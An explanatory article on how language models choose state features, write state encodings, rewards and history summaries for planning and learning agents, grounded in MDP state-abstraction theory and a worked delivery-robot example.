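# Language models that choose state abstractions and write world models for planning and learning agents

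## What a decision frame is and how one can be wrong

A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of writing to continue a piece of text. Since 2023, researchers have used language models to write descriptions of problems for other programs to solve, a job engineers used to do by hand. The other program may be a planner, which works out a course of action before acting, or a learner, which improves by trial and error. Before it can start, either one needs a description of which facts to track, which actions are available, what each action does and what counts as success. An agent is anything that chooses actions, and its *decision frame* is the states, actions, rules and goal it uses to reason about a choice.

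The frame for a robot that carries parcels through an office building could contain the robot's position, its battery charge and the parcel's destination. Its designers would probably leave out the colour of the walls and the names of the people in the corridor. They might also mistakenly leave out whether the floor is wet. Engineers make dozens of such choices for any machine, mostly without comment, and these choices affect everything the planner or learner does afterwards, because neither can use a fact that its frame leaves out.

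### Decision problems in formal terms

The standard formal decision problem is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2017) defines it as a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function $T(s,a,s')$ that gives the probability of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ after action $a$, a reward function $R(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that sets how much the agent prefers a reward now to the same reward later. "Markov" means that the transition probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent reached that state.

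A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. Its value in a state, $V(s)$, is the total discounted reward that an agent can expect if it follows the policy from there on. $Q^*(s,a)$ is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts optimally afterward. An agent that has $Q^*$ can act optimally by taking the action with the highest $Q^*$ value in each state.

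An agent that has the transition and reward functions can plan by predicting the results of each course of action and comparing them before it acts. A *world model* is anything that predicts what an action will do in a given state, and the two functions together are a complete one. An agent without a world model can still learn a policy through reinforcement learning, by acting and recording what follows.

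Both methods slow down as the number of states grows. Abel and colleagues point out that a robot moving objects into place can plan in time polynomial in the number of states, but that number grows exponentially with the number of objects. Thirty yes-or-no facts give more than a billion combinations. Nobody can plan over all of them, so someone has to leave some facts out.

A *state abstraction* is a function $\phi$ that maps detailed states to a smaller set of abstract states. The agent treats all detailed states that map to the same abstract state as one state. It then needs rewards and transitions for each abstract state, and the usual method is to take a weighted average over the detailed states in the group, with weights that sum to one. This method doesn't specify the weights. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Vereecken, Dickens and Russo, 2026)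 stresses that a single abstraction therefore admits many abstract MDPs, one for each choice of weights.

They also show that merging states carelessly can destroy the Markov property. In their example, an agent in state 1 moves to state 2a if it takes action *a* and to state 2b if it takes action *b*. Action *a* then leads from 2a to state 3 and from 2b to state 4. If 2a and 2b are merged, the probability that *a* leads from the merged state to state 3 is 1 if the agent's previous action was *a* and 0 if it was *b*. No single probability in the abstract model can be right for both cases, and an average would describe neither.

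### Savage's small world and grand world

Statisticians met the same difficulty in studying human choice. In *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, Savage (1972) imagines a man who finds five good eggs broken into a bowl and a sixth, unbroken, beside it. He can break the sixth egg into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. The world has two states, egg good and egg rotten. If he also does not know whether one rotten egg spoils a six-egg omelet, Savage says the analysis should have four states, one for each combination of the egg's condition and the answer to that question.

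The description of the state could be extended until it covered the whole history of the universe, and a person would then make one decision in his life, a choice among complete policies for living it. Savage associates this ideal with the proverb "Look before you leap" and calls it "utterly ridiculous" when carried to its extreme, because the task is beyond human power even for a picnic or a game of chess. People instead use a *small world*, which neglects some of the distinctions between states of the *grand world*. Each small-world state then stands for a set of grand-world states, which is now called state abstraction. For example, a dozen eggs, each good or rotten, have 4,096 possible states between them. A person who cares only about the one brown egg needs just two states, each covering 2,048 of the original ones.

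Savage leaves the choice of which distinctions to neglect to judgment and experience, writing, "I am unable to formulate criteria for selecting these small worlds." Choosing a frame by a formal procedure would itself be a decision that needs a frame. He did try to define a satisfactory small world, and in doing so he found an unpleasant possibility.

Savage's example is a man called Jones who is thinking of buying a convertible. In the small world the convertible is a definite prize, but in the grand world its worth depends on whether Jones gets his long holiday somewhere warm, whether his family stays healthy and whether prices rise. Savage showed that such a small world can satisfy all his postulates of rational choice and still yield wrong probabilities, because his formula weights each event by how much the prizes are worth when it happens. Suppose Jones thinks a warm summer is as likely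 as a cold one, and a convertible is worth 3 to him in a warm summer and 1 in a cold one. If he is offered bets with the convertible as the prize, he will bet as if a warm summer had a probability of 1.5 / (1.5 + 0.5), or 75%. His choices are consistent with one another, and an observer confined to the small world could not find the mistake. Savage thought the risk of this error remote, but he had no workable test for it and admitted that this was a reason for caution.

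Some later writers restrict Bayesian decision theory, the method of assigning probabilities and maximising expected utility, to small worlds more strictly than most of its users do. *Making decisions in large worlds* argues that the theory cannot be the whole answer when some possibilities cannot be worked through in advance. Similarly, a planner's optimal policy is optimal for its frame, and how good that policy is in the building depends on what the frame left out.

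### When it is safe to ignore a difference

For MDPs, there are, at least in theory, better ways to assess a decision frame than judgment and experience. *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) brings earlier proposals into one framework, and this section needs only two of its conditions.

*Model-irrelevance* lets two states merge only if they have the same one-step behaviour. Every action must bring the same reward in both, and must lead with the same probability to each abstract state:

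$$\phi(s_1)=\phi(s_2)\ \Rightarrow\ R(s_1,a)=R(s_2,a)\ \text{ and }\ \sum_{s'\in z}T(s_1,a,s')=\sum_{s'\in z}T(s_2,a,s')$$

for every action $a$ and every abstract state $z$. The sums matter. The two states need not lead to the same detailed states, only to the same groups, so a robot may ignore wall colour even though the colour of the next corridor varies. Zhang, Luo and Baltieri (2026), in *Compositional Behavioral Semantics for State Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, who treat the same requirement as a structure-preserving map between two systems, call it deliberately strong and note that many useful abstractions fail it.

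*Q\*-irrelevance* is a weaker condition than model-irrelevance. It allows two states to merge if $Q^*(s_1,a)=Q^*(s_2,a)$ for every action, even if their immediate rewards or transitions differ. Suppose one customer pays 10 at the door, another pays 10 when the robot is back at the depot, and the robot does not discount later rewards. Model-irrelevance keeps the two customers apart because their immediate rewards differ. Under Q\*-irrelevance, the robot can treat them as one, since each route earns the same total with either customer.

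Under both conditions, the best policy for the abstract problem is also a best policy for the full one, as Walsh, Li and Littman restate in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*. Their test case shows how much abstraction can shrink a problem, and also where the Q\* condition is stricter than necessary. An agent moves about a small grid, and the state records its position together with a Colour and a Counter, each with $d$ possible values. One action raises the Counter for a fixed penalty, and another raises the Colour for a penalty that grows with the current Colour. Q\*-irrelevance drops the Counter, which cuts the number of states from the order of $d^2$ to the order of $d$. But it must preserve the correct value of every action, including those that a sensible agent never takes. It therefore keeps the Colour, which affects the value of the colour-raising action but not the best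 action or its value.

The larger difficulty is that testing model-irrelevance requires the model, and testing Q\*-irrelevance requires the solution that the abstraction was supposed to make feasible to compute. Abel and colleagues note that exact abstractions often require solving for optimal behaviour, "thereby defeating the purpose of abstraction". They add that in many environments no two states are exactly alike, so an exact condition would merge none of them.

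Their remedy is tolerance. Let two states merge when their $Q^*$ values differ by at most $\varepsilon$ for every action, and scale all rewards to lie between 0 and 1. Then, for every state $s$,

$$V^*(s)-V^{\phi}(s)\ \le\ \frac{2\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $V^*$ is the best achievable value and $V^{\phi}$ is the value that the agent gets when it solves the abstract problem and then acts on the answer in the real one. In words, an agent that lumps together nearly equivalent states loses at most twice the tolerance, multiplied by the square of $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is roughly the number of steps that the agent looks ahead.

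The square makes the bound loose. With $\gamma = 0.9$, no policy can be worth more than 10, and a tolerance of 0.01 caps the loss at 2. A tolerance of 0.05 raises the cap to 10, which is no constraint because no agent could lose more than that. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound is already uninformative at a tolerance of 0.005. Actual losses can be far smaller than this worst case, but the bound guarantees little for an agent with a long horizon unless the states it merges are very nearly the same. The tolerance $\varepsilon$ also still refers to $Q^*$. Abel and colleagues expect a planner to have a rough idea of such quantities before it has fully solved the problem. That is plausible for a planner that already has a good model, but it doesn't help an agent that has yet to acquire one.

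### Three errors and a wet floor

A frame can go wrong in three ways. An *omitted distinction* is a difference between states that matters for the decision but that the frame ignores. A *superfluous distinction* is a difference that the frame keeps even though it does not matter. A *false rule* is an untrue statement in the frame about how the world behaves. The delivery robot can make all three mistakes, and a numerical example will show that they differ in how much harm they do and how they are discovered.

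A robot gets a reward of 10 for delivering a parcel. The short route succeeds on a dry floor, but on a wet floor the robot slips and breaks the parcel, for a reward of −10. The long route always succeeds, and its reward is 7 after a deduction for the extra time. The floor is wet on 30% of days, and the robot can see whether it is wet before it sets off.

A robot whose frame includes wetness takes the short route on dry days and the long one on wet days. It earns an average of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 7 = 9.1 a day, the most possible here.

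Suppose the frame leaves out wetness, and the robot learns each route's average reward from experience. The short route averages 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4, so the robot takes the long route every day and gets 7. Abstract MDPs are built from weighted averages like this 4, whose weights are 0.7 and 0.3, but the short route's reward on any given day is either 10 or −10. The robot's reasoning is correct given its frame, and a thousand more deliveries would only make its estimate of 4 more precise. Because it expects 7 from the long route and gets 7, it has no sign that ignoring wetness loses it an average of 2.1 a day.

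The robot could also earn less than 7, because its estimate for the short route depends on the days on which it gathered data. If it gathered the data in a dry month, when the floor was wet on one day in ten, the short route looks worth 8. The robot then takes that route all year and earns 4. The short route also averages 7 when the floor is wet on 15% of days, and above that share it is the worse choice. An omitted distinction therefore does limited damage while the conditions in the data match the conditions of use, but the damage can grow when they differ.

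A false rule can cause harm without any data. Suppose somebody has written into the frame that the short route always succeeds. The robot predicts 10, takes the short route every day and earns 4 on average. Adding wetness back to the states changes nothing if the rule stays the same, because the robot notices the wet floor but still predicts success and crosses it. A distinction must appear in both the states and the rules before it can alter a choice. In one respect this error is the easiest of the three to find, because on the first wet day the prediction is 10 and the result is −10, but a planner that trusts its model doesn't compare the two.

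| Robot's frame | Value it expects from the short route | What it does | Average earnings per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks wetness, true rules | 10 if dry, −10 if wet | Short if dry, long if wet | 9.1 |
| Ignores wetness, has learned the average | 4 | Always long | 7 |
| Rule: the short route always succeeds | 10 | Always short | 4 |

The table omits the superfluous distinction because it does not lower what the robot earns in the end, but it does slow learning. Suppose the frame also includes wall colour, which has eight possible values. The robot now sorts its experience into 16 cases, wet and dry for each colour, when 2 would be enough. Suppose also that it already knows the reward for the long route and has to try the short one once in each case to learn its reward. After it breaks a parcel on a wet floor with green walls, it cannot apply the result to blue walls, so it breaks another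 one there. It breaks eight parcels in all, and each time it earns 17 less than the 7 it would have earned on the long route. The total loss is 136, against 17 for a robot with the two-case frame, which breaks only one parcel.

After that the loss stops. The robot that omits wetness keeps losing 2.1 a day and has lost more than 136 after 65 deliveries. On these numbers, keeping a useless fact is better than dropping a useful one, provided the robot works there for a few months. But the balance shifts fast as useless facts accumulate, because each irrelevant yes-or-no feature doubles the number of cases. Ten of them turn 2 cases into 2,048, and a robot that has to break a parcel in each of the 1,024 wet cases to learn will not work there long enough to make up the loss.

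The loss bound is informative for only some mergers here. A day's delivery is a single decision, so $\gamma$ is 0 and the bound is $2\varepsilon$. On a scale from 0 to 1, the short route's value differs by the full range between wet and dry floors, so $\varepsilon$ is 1 and the bound is larger than any possible loss. The bound is more useful for two kinds of dry floor, vinyl and tile, on which the robot drops the parcel 1% and 2% of the time. The short route is worth 9.8 on vinyl and 9.6 on tile, so $\varepsilon$ is 0.01 and merging them loses at most 0.4 in the original units. The actual loss is zero because the short route is the better one on both.

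Whether a distinction matters also depends on the rest of the frame and on the building. If the floor is never wet, or always wet, tracking wetness gains nothing. If the long route is closed and the robot must deliver regardless, wetness affects the robot's reward but not what it should do. So no list of important facts can be right for every decision. Designers also can't anticipate everything, and may omit a distinction they never thought of, such as whether a fire door on the short route is locked. *Rationality, decisions and large worlds* uses the term state space uncertainty for situations in which the states an agent has constructed are not exhaustive and contingencies it did not foresee can occur.

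### Knowing what matters before there are data

Experience can teach an agent a lot about distinctions its frame already contains, but much less about those it lacks. If a robot's log records only date, route and outcome, no analysis of the log will identify wetness as a factor. At best, the log will suggest that some unrecorded factor matters, because the short route sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails for no visible reason. If the robot always takes the long route, its log won't contain even that evidence.

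The candidates therefore have to come from outside the data. Jong and Stone list two traditional sources of an abstraction, human prior knowledge and computation from an already supplied model, and say that discovering such structure automatically is harder than learning a policy. They proposed discovering abstractions in easy problems and transferring them to hard ones. Walsh and colleagues built on that idea. They accepted that finding the abstraction in the source problems would take a lot of work, because the agent could then use it elsewhere with little effort. Both approaches first need a set of related problems that an agent can solve without the abstraction.

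A language model offers a cheaper version of the first source. Its training text includes cleaning manuals, accident reports, packing instructions and complaints about broken deliveries. If asked which facts matter to a robot that carries fragile parcels down a corridor, it can include the wet floor and leave out the wall colour before the robot has made a single trip. In the example, the resulting frame gains 2.1 a day over the frame that omits wetness, and breaks seven fewer parcels than the frame that includes colour.

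Such text contains general knowledge about floors. The 30%, the 7 and the 10 are specific to this building, so a language model that supplies them is guessing. The general knowledge can also be wrong for a particular building. Suppose this one has a rubber floor on which the robot never slips. A rule that wet floors break parcels would then send the robot the long way round on every wet day, where it would get 7 instead of 10. Since the robot would never try the short route in the wet, its own records would contain no evidence against the rule.

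## Choosing and computing state features

A language model can contribute general knowledge to a decision frame in two ways. It can choose from a list of facts that someone else wrote, or it can write a program that computes new quantities from the facts already in the frame. Roboticists tried the first on images of objects on a table, and reinforcement learning researchers tried the second on simulated walking bodies and robot hands. The main papers on both date from 2024 and used versions of GPT-4, which OpenAI has since replaced several times, so their scores are weak evidence of what a current model can do. This section still describes their procedures in detail because later work has mostly varied them.

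### Selecting from a list

Suppose a person records one demonstration by steering a robot to pick up an orange and hand it to her. The recording is consistent with fetching any object, any fruit or only oranges. *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions* (Peng, Sucholutsky et al., 2024) uses this example to show why a few demonstrations rarely settle which features matter. An instruction such as "bring me a fruit" helps a lot if the system can tell which objects are fruits. The paper's method, Language-Guided Abstraction (LGA), gets that knowledge from GPT-4 and the movements from the recording.

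LGA first turns the camera image into a list of features in words, such as the name, colour and location of each object. A language model then picks the features relevant to the instruction. LGA converts this selection into a mask, an image in which the pixels of relevant objects are 1 and all others are 0. Finally, a neural network learns from the demonstrations which action to take for each mask.

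This last step is imitation learning, in which a policy learns to reproduce what a demonstrator did. The policy $\pi$ minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LGA}}=\mathbb{E}_{(s,a,\ell)}\left[\,\lVert \pi(\hat f(s,\ell))-a\rVert^2\,\right],$$

where $s$ is the image, $\ell$ the instruction, $a$ the demonstrator's action and $\hat f$ the first three steps together. If the policy would put the gripper 2 cm from where the demonstrator put it, that moment adds 4 to the average. The ordinary version of this method uses $\pi(s,\ell)$ instead, so the network must learn from the same few demonstrations what the words mean, which objects they refer to and how to move. In LGA the network never receives the instruction.

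The function $\hat f$ is a state abstraction in the sense of the previous section. If only the bowl is relevant, a scene with a bowl and a green star gives the same mask as a scene with the same bowl and a blue cross, so a policy that has learned to handle one can handle the other.

Peng and colleagues tested LGA in VIMA, a simulator in which a robot arm moves objects on a table. VIMA has 29 object types and 81 colours or textures, which makes 2,349 combinations. They asked GPT-4 about one type or one colour at a time, so each task took 110 questions. The prompt listed every type and colour and asked whether, given the command, the target object could have that property. GPT-4 reasoned step by step and then answered yes or no. These answers can only describe a set of types combined with a set of colours, so the selection for "a red heart or a blue star" would also include blue hearts and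 red stars. None of the test commands had this form.

In nine of the 13 scenarios, the arm had to fetch something, such as the red heart, anything tiger-coloured, a consonant in a warm colour or something to drink water out of. In two it had to rotate an object, and in two it had to sweep a block across the table without touching a pan or a line. The rotation tasks show why the method needs demonstrations as well as words. GPT-4 can work out that the object to turn is a pan, but the method gets the angle, perhaps 125 degrees, from a demonstration.

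For each scenario, the researchers trained policies on 10 to 50 demonstrations and measured success on 20 test scenes. They also used the selected features to generate the training scenes, so a list that is too long spreads the demonstrations over objects the task doesn't involve, and one that is too short leaves out objects it does involve. Here too, superfluous distinctions mostly increase the data needed, while omitted ones can make the task impossible.

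In a comparison of GPT-4 with people, 18 participants from around MIT each did the same tasks twice, once selecting the relevant features by hand and once correcting a list GPT-4 had filled in. Half began with each version. Whether people or GPT-4 selected the features, policies built on them did better at every number of demonstrations than policies that learned from the unmasked image. One of the unmasked baselines added random noise to the demonstrations, which usually makes imitation less brittle. Another received the outlines of all the objects without any indication of which mattered. GPT-4's selections led to about the same success as the hand-made ones and took people far less time (p < 0.001). Human corrections added little to the success rate.

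GPT-4's lists contained mistakes. For "a vowel with multiple colours", it accepted plain yellow and plain dark green, and it accepted yellow swirl but rejected red swirl. A letter A in red swirl would therefore be missing from the mask, and the policy would have nothing to pick up. For the warm-coloured consonant, GPT-4 accepted a dark red and green stripe but not a red and green one. Each colour was a separate question, so nothing kept the answers consistent. The researchers' answer key is also flawed, since its list of consonants omits T, which GPT-4 included.

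Masking also helped when the test scenes differed from the training scenes, for example when a policy trained on red and blue objects faced pink ones, or an extra object it had never seen. In four such scenarios, the policies that used masks did better than the noise-trained baseline. They also handled ambiguity better, such as when a policy trained on scenes with either a tomato or an apple was shown both and told "Bring me a fruit."

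In one variant, Peng and colleagues gave the network the raw image alongside the mask. They call this the more conservative choice, since the policy still receives the pixels of an object that GPT-4 wrongly rejects. This variant also beat the baseline in these tests, but it lets the network again pick up accidental patterns in the background, which the mask was meant to remove. Another variant, which passed on the selected features only as words, did worse than the versions with a mask.

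All of these results assume perfect perception, because the simulator supplied the exact outline and name of every object. The researchers also tried the complete method on Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm, using one demonstration each for fetching fruit and throwing away a drink. A segmentation program found the objects and a captioning program named them. They report that Spot completed both tasks consistently. Most of the failures they saw happened when the segmentation program found an object but the captioning program described it poorly, because the language model cannot select an object that has been given the wrong name.

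A captioner also needs a word for the feature. Peng and colleagues assume that relevant features are visible in a single image, that a program can outline them, and that somebody can put them into words. They give relative position as an example of a feature that is hard to put into words. One task in the user study asked for the letter that comes earliest in the alphabet, so whether R is correct depends on which other letters are on the table, and no fixed list of relevant types can express that. GPT-4 approved every letter except V, although V is correct whenever it is the only letter there. A wet patch on the floor would also be difficult for the delivery robot of the previous section, since the patch has no clear outline and a captioner may just write "floor".

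### How much a name reveals

In LGA, GPT-4 chose features from their names and an instruction, without any demonstrations. Other researchers have measured the same ability on tabular data, where it can be compared with a well-understood statistical method.

LMPriors (2022) asks a language model whether each column of a table should help to predict the outcome, and uses the probabilities that the model assigns to words. *LLM-Select* (Jeong, Lipton and Ravikumar, 2024) uses the text that the model writes instead, a contrast drawn in the survey *Large Language Models for Constructing and Optimizing Machine Learning Workflows* (2024). It gives the model only the feature names and a description of the task, and asks, for example, for a score of how important blood pressure is for predicting heart failure. GPT-4's choices were competitive with those of the LASSO, a standard regression method that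 sets the weights of unhelpful features to zero, even though the LASSO has to see the data and GPT-4 did not. In *Exploring Large Language Models for Feature Selection* (Li, Tan and Liu, 2024), selection from descriptions gave better results than selection from sample values that the model receives as numbers.

*When Do LLMs Help with Feature Selection?* (2026) was a more careful test. It fixed the number of selected features, because a selector that returns more features may score better whatever their quality. It also hid the identity of the dataset and the target, because a model may recognise a famous dataset and recall which columns matter. The results across 18 datasets were mixed. Meaningful names substantially improved the choices of Qwen-7B, a small open model, when the task was to predict a number. The effect was smaller and varied by dataset when the task was to predict a category.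 Extra training by reinforcement learning changed what the model selected, but gave no consistent advantage over the model without it or over classical methods. The models tested are much smaller than the leading ones, so the results are weak evidence about leading models.

The survey also warns that a model's choice of features could be biased and lead to worse predictions for some groups of people. It mentions two remedies, human review and combining the model's choices with methods that use the data.

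Another limitation is that these tests measure how well a feature predicts an outcome, while a decision frame needs only the features that can change which action is best. Suppose the delivery robot's customers tip 2 on Fridays. The day of the week then helps predict the robot's reward, so a good predictive selector would keep it. But the robot gets the tip by either route, so the day never changes which route is best.

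### Goals and preferences

The same objects can require different features under different instructions, and an instruction may not state all of a person's preferences. *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (2024) extends LGA to such cases by using changes in the person's behaviour as additional evidence. Suppose someone showing a robot how to fetch a cup steers it around a laptop on the direct path. "Bring me the cup" does not mention the laptop, but the detour suggests that it matters. On test tasks that reflected such preferences, abstractions that used this evidence led to better policies than LGA or imitation from the full image.

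*The Synergy of LLMs & RL Unlocks Offline Learning* (Pouplin, Kobalczyk et al., 2025) applies the idea to environments that can be described in text. Its method, TEDUO, starts from a record of states and actions without reward labels and a list of goals in plain language. A language model writes a different abstraction for each goal. In BabyAI, a grid world with rooms, doors and objects, an example abstraction turns every irrelevant object into a wall, drops the colour of open doors, and marks the object to pick up and the place to put it. A simple learning algorithm then learns a policy for each goal.

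The abstraction reduced the number of distinct states by 10% on average, and the algorithm learned more from the same amount of data. A larger reduction came from asking only which features show that the goal has been reached, which took about 20% of the original states. Turning objects into walls is also risky because it can introduce a false rule. This is harmless while the agent can walk around the objects, but if a ball lies in the only doorway, the abstract world has no route to the goal, although in the real world the agent could pick up the ball.

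Much of TEDUO's final success rate comes from a training step that follows the abstraction. On training goals, the abstract problems and the simple learner gave a success rate of 16%, which rose to 65% after the researchers used the resulting policies to train a language model with 8 billion parameters to act.

### Computing new features

LGA and similar methods remove information from the state. Another method adds features that contain no new information, and it is less obvious why this should help.

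*LLM-Empowered State Representation for Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a maze in which the state consists of the agent's coordinates and the target's. GPT-4 added the distance between the two. A network given only the coordinates has to learn to compute that distance by trial and error, and the agent learned faster with the distance supplied. The method, LESR, gives the agent the state $(s, F(s))$, where $s$ is the raw state and $F$ is a program written by the language model. No two states merge, so this is not an abstraction in the strict sense. Because $F$ takes only the raw state as input, it cannot recover information missing from that state, which Wang and colleagues list as a limitation.

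The procedure runs in rounds:

1. GPT-4 receives a description of the task and of each number in the raw state. It writes a Python function $F$ that computes new features and a second function $G$ that computes an extra reward from the raw and new features together.
2. A program draws several such pairs and trains a separate agent with each for a short time.
3. GPT-4 receives the performance of each agent and an estimate, for each feature, of how smoothly the reward depends on it. It comments on these results and writes new functions in the next round.
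4. After the last round, a fresh agent trains at full length with the best pair, without any further calls to the language model.

The measure of smoothness is the Lipschitz constant. For a function $u$ from a feature to the reward, it is the steepest slope between any two data points:

$$\mathrm{Lip}(u)=\sup_{x_1\neq x_2}\frac{|u(x_1)-u(x_2)|}{|x_1-x_2|}.$$

If two moments differ by 0.1 in the feature and by 5 in the reward, the reward's Lipschitz constant is at least 50. A small constant should help a network learn from limited samples, because each known value limits what nearby values can be. Wang and colleagues prove a version of this, showing that a smaller constant reduces the upper bound on the network's worst error. They also show that a smoother reward reduces the upper bound on how abruptly the value function can change. In Ant, a simulated four-legged body, the constant fell from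 560.2 for the raw state to 168.1 for the new features.

The proof assumes that the new representation only rearranges the existing data points, but a Python function can also rescale them. Multiplying a feature by 1,000 cuts its constant by a factor of 1,000, though only the units have changed. Judging each feature separately can also mislead. The delivery robot could have two similarly rainy days in its log, with wetness readings of 0.80 and 0.81. On one it took the short route and got −10, and on the other it took the long route and got 7. The slope is 17 / 0.01 = 1,700, so wetness scores very badly even though it is the one fact that should decide the route. LESR limits the harm by using the estimates only as feedback for GPT-4's next attempt and by also giving GPT-4 each agent's performance.

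Wang and colleagues compared LESR with TD3, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that LESR uses for training. After a million steps, LESR averaged 29% more reward over five tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator, and its success rate averaged 30 percentage points higher over six robotics tasks. The gains varied widely between tasks. Reward was 93% higher on a swimming task and 7% to 23% higher on the other four MuJoCo tasks, which averaged 13%. LESR raised the success rate from 7% to 91% at pushing a block, but only from 0% to 7% in the largest maze.

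LESR's advantage was larger early in training. After 300,000 steps, it had 91% more reward than TD3 on the MuJoCo tasks, so part of its benefit is learning from less experience. The researchers also tested LESR with one component removed at a time, and they ran Eureka, in which a language model writes only the reward.

| Version | Gain in reward over TD3, MuJoCo tasks | Gain in success rate over TD3, robotics tasks |
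|---|---|---|
| Full LESR | 29% | 30 points |
| Without the extra reward | 24% | 8 points |
| Without the new features in the agent's state | 21% | 6 points |
| One round, without feedback | 3% | 10 points |
| Eureka | −2% | 8 points |

Which component matters depends on the task. In block pushing, the success rate was 78% without the extra reward and 6% without the new features. In the open maze, it was 0% without the extra reward and 15% without the new features, compared with 17% for the full method. Each figure is an average over five runs, and some differences are probably noise, such as the version without the extra reward doing better than the full method in Ant.

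### The model that writes the features also writes the reward

The results above come from LESR, in which GPT-4 changed both the state features and the reward. The agent maximises $r + w\,r^i$, where $r$ is the task's own reward, $r^i$ is the reward GPT-4 wrote and $w$ is a weight. The extra reward can change the agent's goal, whereas the new features change what it can easily learn.

The delivery robot with a correct frame tracks wetness and earns 9.1 a day. Suppose a language model adds a penalty of 4 for using the short route because corridors can be slippery. On dry days the short route is now worth 10 − 4 = 6 to the robot and the long route 7, so it takes the long route every day and earns 7. Its states and world model are correct, but it loses 2.1 a day, as much as if it could not see the floor. LESR guards against this by trying several candidates, so that a harmful reward should lose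 to a better one. This works only if the candidates include a better one and the short training runs are long enough to show the difference. TEDUO could fail in a similar way, because the language model that writes the abstraction also judges which states satisfy the goal. Those judgments were nearly always correct in BabyAI, but a goal like "pick up the red ball" is easier to judge than a vaguer request.

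### Asking once or several times, replacing or adding

LGA asks GPT-4 each question once, whereas LESR uses feedback to revise the language model's answers. In LESR's own comparison, a single round of ten candidates achieved little on the MuJoCo tasks, so the gain seems to come from the feedback and not just from more attempts. The two methods are not directly comparable, because choosing the objects relevant to "bring me a heart" is easier than finding a formula that will help a simulated body swim, and a person can check the chosen objects at a glance.

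The methods also differ in whether they keep the original state. LGA replaces it, so if the language model wrongly judges something irrelevant, the agent permanently loses that information. LESR adds features to the original state, so a useless feature only requires some extra learning. On the MuJoCo tasks, agents that received only the new features did worse than agents that also received the raw state. But keeping the whole state also keeps its irrelevant details. These hardly matter in a state of a few dozen numbers but matter a great deal in a camera image, which may be why LGA masks images.

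The features LESR wrote were fairly stable across runs. In all four runs on the swimming task, GPT-4 included the joint angles, the relative angles between neighbouring links and the kinetic energy. It included the distance moved in three runs and the total torque in one. The features also helped two other learning algorithms, with average gains of 34 and 20 percentage points on the robotics tasks, although one of the algorithms did not improve on the hammering task.

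*LERO* (2025) uses a language model to help train teams of agents, each of which observes only part of the scene. The model writes reward code and code that combines an agent's observations into a smaller description of the whole situation, and it revises the observation code after seeing the results of training. *LLM-Driven Composite Neural Architecture Search for Multi-Source RL State Encoding* (2025) has the model design the neural network that processes the state, and revise the design based on training results. The network then learns its own features, which avoids committing to particular formulas, but a person can no longer read the features and notice that something is missing.

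### An abstraction optimised for one agent

By 2026 the agent itself was often a language model. Such an agent usually receives the full record of its actions and observations, which grows with every step. In *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents*, Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues (2026) treat this as a state abstraction problem and ask how much of the record a given agent can do without.

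Their abstraction is a Python program $\phi$ that updates a short summary after each step, $s_t=\phi(s_{t-1},o_t,a_{t-1})$, from the previous summary, the new observation and the last action. The agent then acts on the summary and its instructions alone. The agent $\pi$ never changes, and a search looks for the program that solves

$$\max_{\phi}\; J(\pi\circ\phi)-\lambda\,T(\phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J(\pi\circ\phi)\ge(1-\varepsilon)\,J(\pi_{\text{full}}),$$

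where $J$ is the success rate, $T$ is the average length of the agent's input in tokens (words or pieces of words), and $\pi_{\text{full}}$ is the same agent with the complete record. The tolerance $\varepsilon$ was 10%. The program must also produce a shorter input than a naive one that simply accumulates history.

This condition is much weaker than those in the previous section. It requires only that the agent succeed about as often as before, even if it reaches the goal by a different path, whereas Q\*-irrelevance compares the value of every action in every pair of merged states. Chittepu and colleagues prove that a condition on the loss of success allows every abstraction that a condition on identical behaviour would allow, so the shortest acceptable summary is the same length or shorter. One can check the condition by running the agent, without knowing $Q^*$ or the transition probabilities.

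A language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, also writes the programs. A search algorithm keeps a small population of them and repeatedly asks the model to modify one or combine two. The model sees what the agent did with the summary and with the complete record, which helps it identify information the summary lost. If the new program fails the condition, the model can try up to three times to repair it.

The tests used ALFWorld, a text-based household simulator, and ScienceWorld, which simulates simple science experiments. The search found a separate program for each of ten task types, and the table shows how six of them performed on new instances.

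| Task | Success, full record | Input tokens, full record | Success, learned summary | Input tokens, learned summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up an object and place it | 100% | 281 | 96% | 82 |
| Heat an object and place it | 74% | 555 | 85% | 172 |
| Place two objects | 90% | 430 | 86% | 402 |
| Genetics experiment | 67% | 401 | 83% | 247 |
| Classification of living things | 50% | 395 | 44% | 169 |
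| Forces experiment | 42% | 394 | 75% | 412 |

The improvement on the forces task is not real, because the chosen program kept the last 40 steps, which was the entire episode. Scores on that task also varied widely, and the agent with the full record got 42%, 92% and 58% in three repeated runs. Pooled over three runs on 254 test instances, the summaries gave 81.9% success and the full record 80.2%, a difference that could easily be chance. Keeping only the most recent steps, cut to about the same length as the summaries, gave 71.9%, so selecting what to keep raised success by about ten points. On a longer navigation task in BabyAI, the learned summary cut the average input by 95% with no statistically detectable loss of success.

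The language model's first proposal met the condition in only 2 of the 10 task types, even though the model was far more recent than those in the 2024 studies. Across the ten searches, the best program so far then improved 26 times, and 16 of those improvements came from repairs. This suggests that general knowledge about households and laboratories provides a starting point, but most of the improvement has to come from experience. The ten searches took 5,948 practice episodes and 860 calls to the language model in total. LGA's selection step also called its language model, but it needed no practice episodes.

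The researchers also hid parts of the learned summaries from the agent to see which ones it needed. Hiding the fields that record its progress lowered success by 36 percentage points, and hiding the record of where it had already searched lowered it by 29. Hiding the target made no measurable difference, since the agent's instructions already contain it. In one cleaning task, hiding the flags that mark which objects are clean cut success from 73% to 4%. The agent found the object and then washed it repeatedly until time ran out. It never mentioned these flags in its written reasoning, so reading that reasoning would not have shown that they mattered.

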